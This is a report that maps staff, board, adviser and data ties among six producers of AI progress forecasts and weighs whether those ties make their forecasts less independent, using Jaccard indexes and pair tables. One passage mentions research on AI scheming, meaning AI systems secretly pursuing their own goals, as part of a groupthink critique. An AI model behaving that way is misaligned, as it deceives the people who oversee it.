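# Personnel, Social and Geographic Overlap Among Producers of AI Forecasts

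## The organisations that forecast AI and why their connections matter

AI forecasters try to predict how fast AI systems will progress and when they will reach a given level of ability, such as doing all the work of a software engineer. Journalists, officials and AI companies often quote these forecasts, and most of those they quote come from a handful of sources: Epoch AI, METR, the AI Futures Project, AI Impacts, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, and the people who answer questions about AI on the website Metaculus. These are the main producers, meaning people and organisations that publish forecasts of AI progress or the data and models used to make them.

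Several producers of AI forecasts share staff, donors or data. A tie is any recorded connection of this kind between two producers. Ties are fairly easy to find, but it is much harder to establish how they affect the forecasts. That effect matters to anyone who is reassured or alarmed when several groups arrive at the same date.

### The six producers

Epoch AI supplies much of the data that AI forecasts rely on. According to its *Making sense of AI*, a group of volunteers began gathering figures on hundreds of machine-learning models in 2021, and founded the organisation after their 2022 paper on trends in training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. Epoch publishes databases of models, chips and data centres, and tests new models itself. Since October 2025 it has also combined scores from over three dozen benchmarks (standard tests) into a single number, the Epoch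 Capabilities Index. In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI (2026) counted 21 full-time staff and 987,000 active website users, who include other producers of forecasts. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving told Epoch that its reports were "a frequent source of parameter value estimates" for an updated analysis of AI timelines, and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project said that his team took its figure for the recent rate of software progress from the index.

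METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, measures what AI agents can do on a computer without help. It started as a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and had become a separate organisation by December 2023, according to Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* (2026). METR lists 33 technical and operations staff, in addition to its leadership and policy teams. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have worked with it on pilot risk assessments, and the European AI Office pays it for technical assistance. METR takes no money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models.

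The AI Futures Project is the newest of the six and has a team of seven. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI, runs it. Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor provide most of its funding. It became well known in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and has since published a quantitative forecasting model and a second scenario that sets out its recommendations to US policymakers.

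AI Impacts is older and now much smaller. Katja Grace co-founded it in the mid-2010s and is now its only researcher, working with two support staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. It is best known for a series of surveys on when machine-learning researchers expect AI to reach various milestones. AI Impacts writes for researchers, philanthropists and policymakers, and credits eighteen past contributors, including Kokotajlo.

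Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. It is mainly a funder. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped its founding donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, give away over $4 billion, and that it began supporting AI safety work in 2015. It is on the list because its staff also forecast. As Open Philanthropy, it published long reports on when transformative AI might arrive, and it still uses the answer to guide its grants. It also funds forecasting by others. Epoch AI's *Funders* records a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, more than four times Epoch's total spending in 2025.

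Metaculus, which opened in 2015, collects forecasts from the public, while the other organisations rely on staff. Anyone may enter a probability or a date for a posted question, and the site combines the answers. AI programs also compete on the site, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* rates them as equal to or better than the best humans in the Metaculus Cup, the site's tournament, but this report is about the people who forecast AI.

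### Median dates and time horizons

Forecasters often give a median date, the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Under the new median, Kokotajlo still saw a 50% chance that an automated coder would arrive after mid-2028 or never.

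Part of the reason for the change was a revision at METR. The trend that interested the AI Futures team was the growth of METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, where the length is the time a skilled human would need. METR gives a model a set of software tasks, times human experts on the same tasks, and fits a curve that links the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. If *t* is that time, the curve has the form

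p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b log t)))

where *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to the model's results. The chance of success is one half where a = b log t, so the 50% time horizon is exp(a/b). A demand for 80% success gives a shorter horizon for the same model. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had an 80% horizon of about four hours in early 2026. METR's curve, in other words, predicts that the model will succeed four times in five at a task that takes a human expert four hours. The model itself may need far more or far less time.

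### Three reports or one

Suppose three organisations each publish a report forecasting the same milestone in 2027. If the three teams worked separately and from different data, their agreement is strong evidence, since they would all have had to make the same mistake to be wrong together. But if two of them took their main number from the third, the three reports provide little more evidence than the third alone.

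Something close to this happened in November 2026, when METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch index had been growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that every forecaster on their team now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" likely to arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Lifland's own median had previously been around 2030. The team said the METR report was the biggest single reason for the change. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*,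 collected similar revisions from others, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center.

These forecasts are only partly independent, so they amount to more than one piece of evidence but fewer than the number of names behind them. The AI Futures team ran half a dozen extrapolations and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but two of those rest on the same self-reports of how much AI speeds up staff, and another discards every model run that fails to match METR's estimate. Zvi had shortened his timelines months earlier because of AI companies' public statements, and he still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

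### What the connections might mean

The least flattering reading is that a closely connected field repeats itself. Celia Ford argued this in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published in Transformer in late 2025. She wrote about AI safety research in general, with METR as one of her examples, and disclosed that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

Her argument combines several observations. Donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, fund much of the field; Coefficient Giving alone had put more than $205 million into work on "transformative AI" since January 2024. Organisations tend to hire people they already know, because vetting strangers takes effort. Researchers often publish on web forums that their friends read instead of in journals, where a reviewer might not share their assumptions. Many of them also live together,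 date one another and work in the same few buildings in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. These habits are understandable, but each removes a chance for an outsider to catch a mistake. Ford wrote that the result is a bubble "where groupthink may be mistaken for truth". She pointed to a group of researchers who had raised the same worry about studies of scheming (AI systems that secretly pursue goals of their own). A small, overlapping set of authors, already convinced that very powerful AI was near, had written most of those studies.

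The argument arguably applies more strongly to forecasting than to the research Ford had in mind. A replication can expose a faulty experiment within a month, but a faulty forecast for 2035 can circulate for years before events correct it. Until then, the main check on it is other forecasters, and that check is weak if they all defer to the same few people.

Ford's readers were divided. One, replying to Transformer, called most of the critique "a few years out of date". This reader said that training programmes now recruit well beyond the old circles, that BlueDot Impact advertises on LinkedIn, and that research goes on in government institutes, start-ups and universities as well as nonprofits. The reader also doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. Another gave counterexamples, including a £15 million grant round from the UK's AI Security Institute and close collaboration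 between the *AI 2027* team and the proponents of *AI as Normal Technology*, who expect much slower change. A third thought insularity was simply a consequence of speed, as in any fast-moving field. But someone who runs an AI safety programme agreed that the community doesn't check its own assumptions enough, and one commenter warned that closed groups eventually mistake consensus for truth.

Neither the article nor any of these replies includes a measurement. The point about recruitment is a good one for the field at large, but it applies less to forecasting, where a few long-standing authors still write the best-known reports. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts, is better evidence against the charge. The interviewer met more opposition to the standard views than expected and judged the field more split than an outsider might infer. The sample is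 small and now over two years old, and the interviews concerned AI risk and strategy broadly, but the disagreement shows that the experts don't only repeat one another.

A second reading is that these ties reflect the field's small size. By their own counts, Epoch, METR, the AI Futures Project and AI Impacts together have somewhat more than sixty staff. Anyone with the rare skills these groups want who changes jobs once or twice will probably have a former colleague at another producer. Ford accepts much of this. She calls a tight network unsurprising in a field that "labored almost alone for close to a decade", and notes that academics marry each other so often that the resulting difficulty in finding jobs has a name, the two-body problem. On this view, a list of ties means nothing until it is compared with one for another specialism of similar size. If that list is just as long, the ties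 give no special reason for concern about AI forecasters.

That seems right about blame, but it is less help to a reader with three reports, because a normal amount of connection can still lead to shared errors. The researchers worried about scheming studies drew their warning from the ape-language experiments of fifty years ago, in which scientists read too much into the signs their animals made. Those scientists made this mistake even though they were academics with journals and peer review.

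The third reading reverses cause and effect. It holds that the evidence persuaded people before they gathered. Somebody who concluded in 2016 that AI might transform the world within a couple of decades had good reason to change career, and very few places to go. On this view, such people ended up in the same offices because they already shared that belief. Their agreement would then be what one expects of competent people who have looked at the same facts, and discounting it would penalise them for reaching their conclusion early.

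Even if people held their views before they formed ties with each other, there are two reasons to discount their agreement. First, Ford reports that many of today's prominent safety researchers credit Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings with drawing them into the field, and people convinced by the same essays are not fully independent, even if they had never met. Second, the people who were not convinced may go uncounted. Suppose a thousand people examined the case for short timelines, and the fifty who found it convincing went to work in the field. A poll of only those fifty would show full agreement and leave out the other 950. The order of events can help test whether the views came before the ties, since on Ford's account they should converge afterwards.

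### Shared views and shared errors

All three readings are about why people agree. Agreement is harmless in itself, and forecasters may agree because they are right. If T is the true date, one team's forecast is T + e₁ and another's is T + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are their errors. If both teams give the same date, that proves only that e₁ = e₂. Both errors might be zero, or both might be eight years. Agreement is a concern when a common cause pushes both errors the same way, which can happen even if the forecasters don't know each other.

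METR's time horizon is the obvious candidate for a shared source of error. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, observes that well-known forecasts "often index on this same concept and same data set". He calculates that AI models reach 80% success on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and that estimates on METR's scale overshoot those figures by factors of 33 and 41. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment, and METR had itself expected a gap of up to tenfold between its task lengths and the time a specialist would take. But if he is even roughly right, everyone who used the horizon as a guide to real work made forecasts that were too early, for the same reason. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a subtler fault when he re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The AI systems found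 30-minute tasks hardly more difficult than 2-minute ones, so progressing from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than progressing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Forecasters who took a growth rate from the easier range of the same chart would all be liable to expect too much progress in the next.

The November episode looks like an error in the opposite direction. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, now at METR, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the project's team later inferred from METR's findings. The two connected groups had apparently both been too cautious, though this is not settled. METR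 is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think that rising spending and other inputs explain much of it. Anthropic also had some of the relevant findings redacted. But if Naam and METR are both broadly right, the same small circle has lately overestimated what AI can do at work and underestimated how fast it is improving, so a reader could not correct for the circle's connections just by adding a few years to its forecast dates.

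## Shared employers, boards and advisers

Testing whether the producers' connections affect their forecasts requires first counting the connections, and the count depends heavily on the rules used. For example, Epoch AI's staff page from March 2026 and METR's from November 2026 have one employee in common. Stricter rules reduce the count to zero, and looser ones raise it to three. Each count is defensible, but readers need to know which rule produced it to make much sense of it.

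### Deciding whom to count

The simplest way to count staff is to include everyone on a staff page. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* listed 22 staff, from the director to a finance associate. On 24 November, METR listed 25 technical staff and seven people in operations. Anyone can repeat this count, but it gives a shared bookkeeper the same weight as a shared forecaster.

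Seven of the 22 people at Epoch have "researcher" in their job titles. Counting only researchers comes closer than counting all staff to identifying the people who choose the numbers, and counting only named forecast authors comes closer still. But the groups of authors are very small. Three people signed the AI Futures Project's timelines update of April 2026, so one shared author would be a third of the team. An author-only count also leaves out the people who maintain the indexes and datasets the authors use. For studying shared errors, it is probably best to count researchers and named authors, and to report the all-staff figure alongside so that others can check.

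The next step is to decide what counts as a tie. Two people who work together attend the same meetings every week. A board member approves budgets and can replace the director, but may never see a draft forecast. An adviser might comment on every report or might only have lent a name. Someone who left an organisation in 2021 still has what they learned there, but may not have spoken to their old colleagues since. Contractors do important work but don't appear on staff lists. Each tie should be labelled by type. If they are all added into one score, a reader can't tell five advisers from five shared researchers.

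Two posts overlap in time only if each began before the other ended. Staff pages seldom give start or end dates, but they do show who was listed on a particular day. The last day a person is known to have been listed at one employer and the first day at the next put limits on when that person moved. Even published start dates can disagree. Open Philanthropy's *Joe Carlsmith* gives 2018 as the year the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined, while Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, wrote that he joined full-time at the beginning of 2019. Both can be right if he began part-time, but a count for December 2018 depends on which date is used.

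Dates matter even over short periods because staff lists change quickly. Between early March and 20 April 2026, Epoch AI removed a communications manager from its staff page and added a software engineer and a researcher. A copy of METR's page from 22 November listed 33 technical and operations staff, and a copy from 24 November listed 32, with two names gone and one added. This doesn't necessarily mean that two people left in two days, since one of the copies may have been out of date. But changes of this size can alter a count that depends on one or two shared names. It is therefore best to work from snapshots, meaning lists as they stood on a single date, and to print that date.

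The last step before calculating overlap is matching names across sources. AI Watch, a database of people in AI safety that Issa Rice developed, lists "Richard Korzekwa" at AI Impacts, which itself lists "Rick", and "Eduardo Infante-Roldán" at Epoch, which lists "Edu Roldán". It also has separate entries for Beth Barnes and Elizabeth Barnes, probably the same person, METR's founder. Only Elizabeth appears under the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit in which METR began. Matching on surnames alone would be worse, because it would confuse Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project with Timothy Kokotajlo, whom Rice lists at the Alignment Research Center.

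### The Jaccard index

The usual way to turn two lists into one number is the Jaccard index, which is the number of members the lists share divided by the number of different people on the two lists together. If the lists have *a* and *b* names, and *s* names are on both, then

J = s / (a + b − s)

The formula subtracts the number of shared people because a + b counts each of them twice. The index is 0 when the lists have nobody in common and 1 when they are identical.

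Comparing one organisation's staff lists from two dates gives a reference point for the index. Epoch's March and April lists have 22 and 23 staff, with 21 on both, so J = 21/24, or 0.88. METR's two November lists give 31/34, or 0.91. Two separate organisations will nearly always score far lower.

For more than two organisations, overlap is easiest to count from a table with one row per person and one column per organisation, with a 1 where the person has a tie and a 0 where they don't. The number of people two organisations share is the number of rows with a 1 in both columns. If the table is a matrix X, the diagonal entries of XᵀX give the size of each organisation, and the other entries give the number of people each pair shares. The table below covers the six producers under the loosest sensible rule, which counts any recorded role at any date as a tie. It shows only people with ties to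 more than one producer, because the others lengthen the lists without adding to the overlap.

| | Epoch | METR | AI Futures | AI Impacts | Coefficient Giving | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jean-Stanislas Denain | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alexander Barry | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tom Davidson | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
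| Tamay Besiroglu | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Paul Christiano | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The index stays low when one list is much longer than the other, even if every name on the shorter list is also on the longer one. The AI Futures Project has seven staff. If all seven were also among the 32 names listed for METR, J would be only 7/32, or 0.22. The index should therefore always be reported with the number of shared people and their share of the shorter list.

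### From one shared employee to none

Jean-Stanislas Denain is the employee Epoch and METR have in common. Epoch's March page lists him as a senior researcher, and METR's November page lists him on its technical staff. Anyone who compared the two pages without checking their dates would record him as working for both at the same time.

He may simply have moved from Epoch AI to METR. A 4 October 2026 copy of his Epoch staff profile, *Jean-Stanislas Denain*, still lists him as head of the Insights team, seven weeks before his name appears on METR's list. The newest publication on the profile is from 7 July, so the profile may have been slightly out of date by October. Unless he holds both posts, he changed jobs between July and November. A move would still connect the two organisations, since he would bring to METR the habits of thinking about the same trends that he had at Epoch. But that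 influence would run only from Epoch to METR and begin in the second half of 2026, so it can't explain why forecasts from that spring agreed.

Alexander Barry, a statistician and former independent consultant, went the other way, from METR to Epoch. In *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*, he announced that he would join Epoch on 25 May 2026 to manage the Epoch Capabilities Index. He had just spent a few months working with METR on the statistical model behind its time horizon, and on how far the model's assumptions affect the results. He is missing from METR's staff list because he was a consultant, and from Epoch's because he arrived after April. Because he has worked on two of the measures that other forecasters rely on most, he matters a good deal more to the risk of shared errors than a shared software engineer would. Barry said that he had done his latest analysis of the index before he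 started working with Epoch, and hoped it wouldn't seem too biased.

Epoch AI names METR as a client in 2025, for help building a software engineering benchmark. The table above omits this business tie because it involves no shared person, but a full map would include it.

Here is what happens to the same pair as the rule changes.

| Rule | Shared people | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, with Denain's move dated | 0 | 0 |
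| All staff, March and November lists read together | 1 | 1/53 = 0.019 |
| Epoch's researchers and METR's technical staff only | 1 | 1/31 = 0.032 |
| Everyone on Epoch's page, including board and advisers | 2 | 2/59 = 0.034 |
| The same, plus Barry | 3 | 3/60 = 0.050 |

The overlap in the second and third rows comes from the same man. The index rises by two thirds only because it is divided by fewer people, which is another reason to print the names with it.

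### Epoch's board and its advisers

The additional person in the fourth row is Ajeya Cotra. Epoch's page lists a group of four people without titles, Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra, Jaime Sevilla and María de la Lama, followed by five people with the title of adviser. The four look like a board, and Davidson writes in *About me* that he is on Epoch's board. Cotra's membership is an inference from her being listed in the same group. The inference is fairly safe, but a dataset should mark her membership as probable.

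Sevilla and de la Lama are Epoch's director and its head of operations. Davidson and Cotra are the only two people in the group from outside Epoch, and both used to work at Coefficient Giving, a major funder of Epoch. Davidson worked there when it was still called Open Philanthropy, and has also worked at the UK's AI Security Institute. Cotra joined Coefficient Giving in July 2016, according to its page *Ajeya Cotra*. She led its technical AI safety programme in 2024 and helped with the strategy for its AI grants in 2025, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*.

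When Epoch AI announced its launch in 2022, it described its work as a close collaboration with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the research group Rethink Priorities, and it named Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, as an adviser. Epoch and the funder have therefore had personnel ties for about four years, first through Davidson and now through former employees of the funder who apparently sit on Epoch's board.

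These are the closest ties between any two of the six, but nothing here shows that either board member has influenced a grant or a forecast. A small research group that wants directors who understand AI forecasting will find that many qualified candidates have worked at the field's largest funder. Still, a board normally provides an outside check, and both of the outsiders on Epoch's board come from Coefficient Giving. If Coefficient Giving's researchers had shared a blind spot about AI progress, Epoch's board would be unlikely to notice it.

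Daniel Kokotajlo is the adviser who matters most for forecasts. He was a research adviser to Epoch in both March and April 2026 while running the AI Futures Project, so his two roles overlapped, unlike Denain's. We can't tell from the title how much he does. He may suggest which trends to measure, which would give him some say in the evidence that his own forecasts later cite, or he may only take a call twice a year, in which case the tie would barely matter. None of the other four advisers (Virginia Blanton, Neil Thompson, Nitarshan Rajkumar and Miles Brundage) appears on the other producers' staff lists.

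Cotra's move to METR is harder to date than Denain's. Her Coefficient Giving profile lists her as a senior adviser and uses the funder's new name, so it was online after the name changed on 18 November 2025. METR lists her by November 2026. Between those dates, Wiblin introduced her on his podcast as a member of METR's technical staff. If she was already at METR by April 2026, or was still on Epoch's board when she joined, then METR and Epoch have shared a person at the same time. This seems likely, but neither page confirms it.

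Wiblin also mentioned that she had recently finished third out of 413 people in a contest to forecast AI developments. Such ties arise because an organisation that hires one of the best AI forecasters it can find also gains her existing connections, whatever it thinks of her views.

### METR's parent and AI Impacts' former contributors

Some ties come from how an organisation began. According to AI Engineer's *METR*, Beth Barnes founded METR in 2022 as ARC Evals, a name it dropped in 2023. Paul Christiano was then running its parent, the Alignment Research Center. METR's *Emma Abele* says Abele started working with Barnes in March 2023 and helped turn the project into an independent nonprofit. She has been on leave since February 2025 but remains an adviser and board member.

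How much of the old team is left? Rice lists 25 people at the Alignment Research Center, in a version of the database from June 2024. Three of them are among the 32 staff on METR's page of 24 November: Megan Kinniment, Lucas Sato and Rae She. Barnes and Abele bring the number to at least five. So about a tenth of today's listed staff go back to the parent organisation, and the person who founded the team still runs METR. (METR's pages even still load from an old address on the centre's website.)

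It isn't obvious whether Christiano should count as connected to METR. He headed the organisation that housed it, but he has no listed role there now. A reasonable rule is to treat a parent organisation and its offshoot as one until they separate and as two afterwards. By that rule, Christiano is connected to METR only until the end of 2023. This matters because Rice lists him at ten organisations, more than anyone else in the database, and counting him as part of METR connects it to two of them, AI Impacts and Open Philanthropy.

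AI Impacts is the extreme case of an organisation whose ties to other producers are mostly in the past. None of the three people now at AI Impacts is on the other producers' staff lists. Among its former contributors, Kokotajlo later went to OpenAI and then the AI Futures Project, and Christiano went to the Alignment Research Center. Zach Stein-Perlman is now at Forethought, an Oxford nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Forethought's *About us* also lists Davidson, who is on Epoch's board. AI Impacts gives no dates for its contributors and doesn't say what each of them did, so these ties are adequate evidence that people knew one another but weak evidence of when.

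The only known link between Epoch's founders and Metaculus is Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's first associate director, who had earlier led strategy for Metaculus. He has since left Epoch with two colleagues to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate ordinary work. We can learn little from this link about the people who forecast AI on Metaculus, because a former head of strategy doesn't set their probabilities. Finding the forecasters' own ties would require matching account names with employees of the other producers, rather than checking staff lists, and would work only for forecasters who have made their identities public.

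### Former employers outside the six

People at different producers may also know each other from a third organization. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute is the clearest example. Rice lists Besiroglu, Christiano and Katja Grace of AI Impacts there. METR's *Megan Kinniment* names it among her past employers, and Open Philanthropy hired the researcher Lukas Finnveden from it in September 2022. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where AI Impacts is based, is another example. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project did safety research there, and Rice's list for it includes Grace, Christiano and Luke Muehlhauser, who is now at Coefficient Giving.

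Having worked at OpenAI is weaker evidence of a connection because the company is so large. Kokotajlo and Barnes both worked there, and Rice also lists Christiano and Epoch's adviser Miles Brundage. Barnes helped the company develop safety targets and studied methods of overseeing AI systems, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*. But Rice counts 363 people at OpenAI, and treating every pair of them as tied would give 65,703 ties, compared with 190 for the 20 people he lists at AI Impacts.

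One way to keep a single large employer from dominating the map is to give each tie from an organisation of *n* people a weight of 1/(n − 1), so that a person's ties there always add up to one. A tie between two former AI Impacts colleagues then has a weight of 1/19, or about 0.05, and a tie between two from OpenAI has a weight of 1/362, or about 0.003. The correction is crude because it doesn't account for whether two people worked there in the same years or on similar problems. Barnes, Christiano and Kokotajlo, for example, all worked on closely related questions, so they are more likely to have met than two random employees.

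### The researchers who left Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving's own forecasting staff have mostly dispersed. Its worldview investigations team, which did long-range research to guide its giving, wound down in the second half of 2025 because its members took other jobs. Around the middle of that year, leadership had closed a separate team that compared priorities among global catastrophic risks. After both teams ended, the part of the organisation that deals with such risks had little room for pure research, though its grantmakers still do some as part of their work.

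Carlsmith, a member of the team, had written on the risk that AI systems might seek power, on scheming, and on how much computation the human brain performs. He left on 31 October 2025 for Anthropic, to help design the character of its Claude models. Finnveden, who may not have belonged to the team, is now a research analyst at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Rice also listed Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood in 2024, before he joined METR.

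With Cotra now at METR and Davidson at Forethought, Coefficient Giving employs fewer people who could co-author a forecast with another producer. But its former researchers work at more of the organizations that publish on AI progress than they did in 2024. Looking only at current employees would therefore suggest that Coefficient Giving's ties to the other producers are weakening in 2026. Career histories, which are surely a better guide to how ideas spread, would show those ties growing stronger.

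### All fifteen pairs

Six producers make fifteen possible pairs. Nine of these have at least one person in common under the loose rule of the table above.

| Pair | Person and kind of tie | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch and METR | Denain, apparent job move | July to November 2026 |
| | Cotra, METR staff and probable Epoch board member | Epoch in March and April 2026; METR by November 2026 |
| | Barry, consultant with METR, then Epoch staff | Joined Epoch on 25 May 2026 |
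| Epoch and AI Futures | Kokotajlo, adviser to one and head of the other | March and April 2026 |
| Epoch and Coefficient Giving | Davidson, former employee, now on Epoch's board | Adviser from 2022; board in 2026 |
| | Cotra, former employee and probable board member | At the funder from 2016 to at least 2025 |
| Epoch and AI Impacts | Kokotajlo, former contributor, later adviser | Contributor before June 2024 |
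| Epoch and Metaculus | Besiroglu, former head of strategy | Before Epoch's launch in 2022 |
| METR and Coefficient Giving | Cotra, job move | November 2025 to November 2026 |
| METR and AI Impacts | Christiano, through METR's parent | Up to the end of 2023 |
| AI Futures and AI Impacts | Kokotajlo, former contributor | Before June 2024 |
| AI Impacts and Coefficient Giving | Christiano, past roles at both | Before June 2024 |

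Epoch is the only producer with a known tie to all five others, partly because it publishes the names of its advisers. Producers that disclose less may have ties that are not public, so Epoch may not be the best connected.

Seven people account for the ties between nine of the fifteen pairs of organisations. Someone with roles at three organisations links three pairs, and Kokotajlo alone accounts for the ties between Epoch, the AI Futures Project and AI Impacts. Without him, only six pairs would be linked. Any later statistical test has to take this into account, because treating his three ties as separate observations would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

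The number of linked pairs falls quickly under stricter definitions. If METR's parent no longer counts, eight pairs remain. Also excluding board members, advisers and consultants, but keeping past jobs and contributors, leaves four or five, depending on Christiano's role at Open Philanthropy, which Rice's lists don't give. If both roles must be current in 2026, there are two: Epoch and the AI Futures Project, certainly linked by Kokotajlo, and Epoch and METR, probably linked by Cotra. If both must be staff jobs held at the same time, there are none.

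That last figure is weak evidence that the organisations are independent. People in a small nonprofit field rarely hold two full-time jobs at once, so a count of simultaneous employees would be near zero however much the organisations had in common. Past jobs and advisory roles are a better measure, and by that measure the producers are well connected to one another, especially Epoch, METR and Coefficient Giving.

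### Whether this is a lot

One baseline for these numbers is chance. If two organisations with *a* and *b* staff, past and present, each hired at random from the same pool of N qualified people, they would share a × b / N people on average. For lists of 22 and 32, a pool of 500 gives an average of 1.4 shared names and about a 75% chance of at least one. With a pool of 5,000, the average is 0.14 and the chance is about 13%. So whether one common researcher is remarkable depends mostly on how many people could do the work. Few people have built statistical models of AI progress, and for that kind of job even 500 may be too high. This supports the view that the staff ties between Epoch and METR are about what one would expect of a small field. It doesn't explain the make-up of Epoch's board so easily, because the pool of possible outsiders is much wider.

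Another profession could serve as a second baseline. Economic forecasters and climate modellers also move between a limited number of institutions and publish predictions that others compare. A fair test would take six of their institutions of similar size, apply the same rules on staff, boards and past jobs, and count how many of the fifteen pairs had someone in common. It would have to include their advisory boards and visiting posts, or the AI forecasters would seem more connected only because someone had searched harder for their ties.

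Rice's database doesn't include such professions, but it covers 155 organisations connected with AI and AI safety, all under the same rules. This allows a rough comparison as of June 2024, using the Alignment Research Center in place of METR, which has no entry.

| Pair | People listed | Shared | Jaccard index | Share of smaller list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 25 and 47 | 11 | 0.18 | 44% |
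| AI Impacts and Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 20 and 185 | 4 | 0.020 | 20% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 363 and 170 | 9 | 0.017 | 5% |
| AI Impacts and Alignment Research Center | 20 and 25 | 1 | 0.023 | 5% |
| Epoch and AI Impacts | 16 and 20 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Epoch and Alignment Research Center | 16 and 25 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The two centres in the top row are both at the University of Cambridge, and by this count they overlapped far more than any two forecasting producers did. The comparison favours the forecasters, because the Cambridge lists include eminent academics who have lent their names to several institutes at once. But it shows that academic research groups can overlap far more than Epoch and METR do.

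Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, but the two companies' index is only 0.017, slightly below what Epoch and METR get from Denain alone. (Rice's lists give nine shared people instead of ten because one company has "Chris Olah" and the other has "Christopher Olah".) Both companies have grown so much since the split that the founders are now a very small share of the total. Two companies can therefore have a low index even if they have a common origin and their senior people know each other very well.

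The database has gaps that matter here. It lists only three people at Open Philanthropy, not including Cotra or Davidson. It lists Kokotajlo at AI Impacts and the Effective Altruism Foundation but not at OpenAI. It also lists Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, at Epoch, though Epoch doesn't name her in its launch announcement or on its 2026 pages. Of its 9,061 recorded positions, 6,172 have no end date, in some cases because the person was still in the job. But it includes 20 of the 21 people whom AI Impacts itself lists.

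The database is useful for finding possible ties but unreliable for ruling them out. It lists no shared people between Epoch and Open Philanthropy, which have the closest ties of all fifteen pairs.

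## Coauthors, reviewers and shared data

Forecasters who have never shared an employer can still write a forecast together or comment on each other's drafts. Staff lists don't show these contacts, but author lists and acknowledgements record some of them. Publications also show where forecasters get their numbers, which probably matters more for shared errors than these contacts do.

### Building a coauthor network

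The table used for staff also works for publications, with one row per publication and one column per person. The same matrix multiplication then counts the publications each pair of people wrote together. Adding each person's employer on the publication date turns this network of people into a network of organisations.

A paper with *n* authors creates n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a two-author paper creates one pair and a thirty-author paper creates 435, though many of the thirty may never have discussed the paper with each other. Weighting each pair by 1/(n − 1), as for large employers, corrects for this. Each pair on the thirty-author paper then counts as 1/29, or about 0.03, while the pair on the two-author paper counts as 1.

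Finding the publications is harder. The usual research databases cover journals, conference proceedings and preprints, while AI forecasters mostly publish on websites and forums. *AI 2027* is a website that includes its supporting forecasts, and the AI Futures Project's regular updates are blog posts. Anyone mapping the field has to collect the author lists by hand, and the lists are untidy. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, the forecasters use only their first names, Daniel, Eli and Brendan. Forums also repost the same text at several addresses, so a program that collects pages can count one work twice.

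### Who wrote and reviewed AI 2027

The AI Futures Project credits Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean with writing the content of the scenario. All four belonged to the project, so their coauthorship adds no link to another producer. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the supporting forecast of when AI would take over coding, has a more mixed byline, with the forecasting company FutureSearch as third author. The byline doesn't give Nikola Jurkovic's employer, so by itself it isn't evidence that METR staff helped write the forecast.

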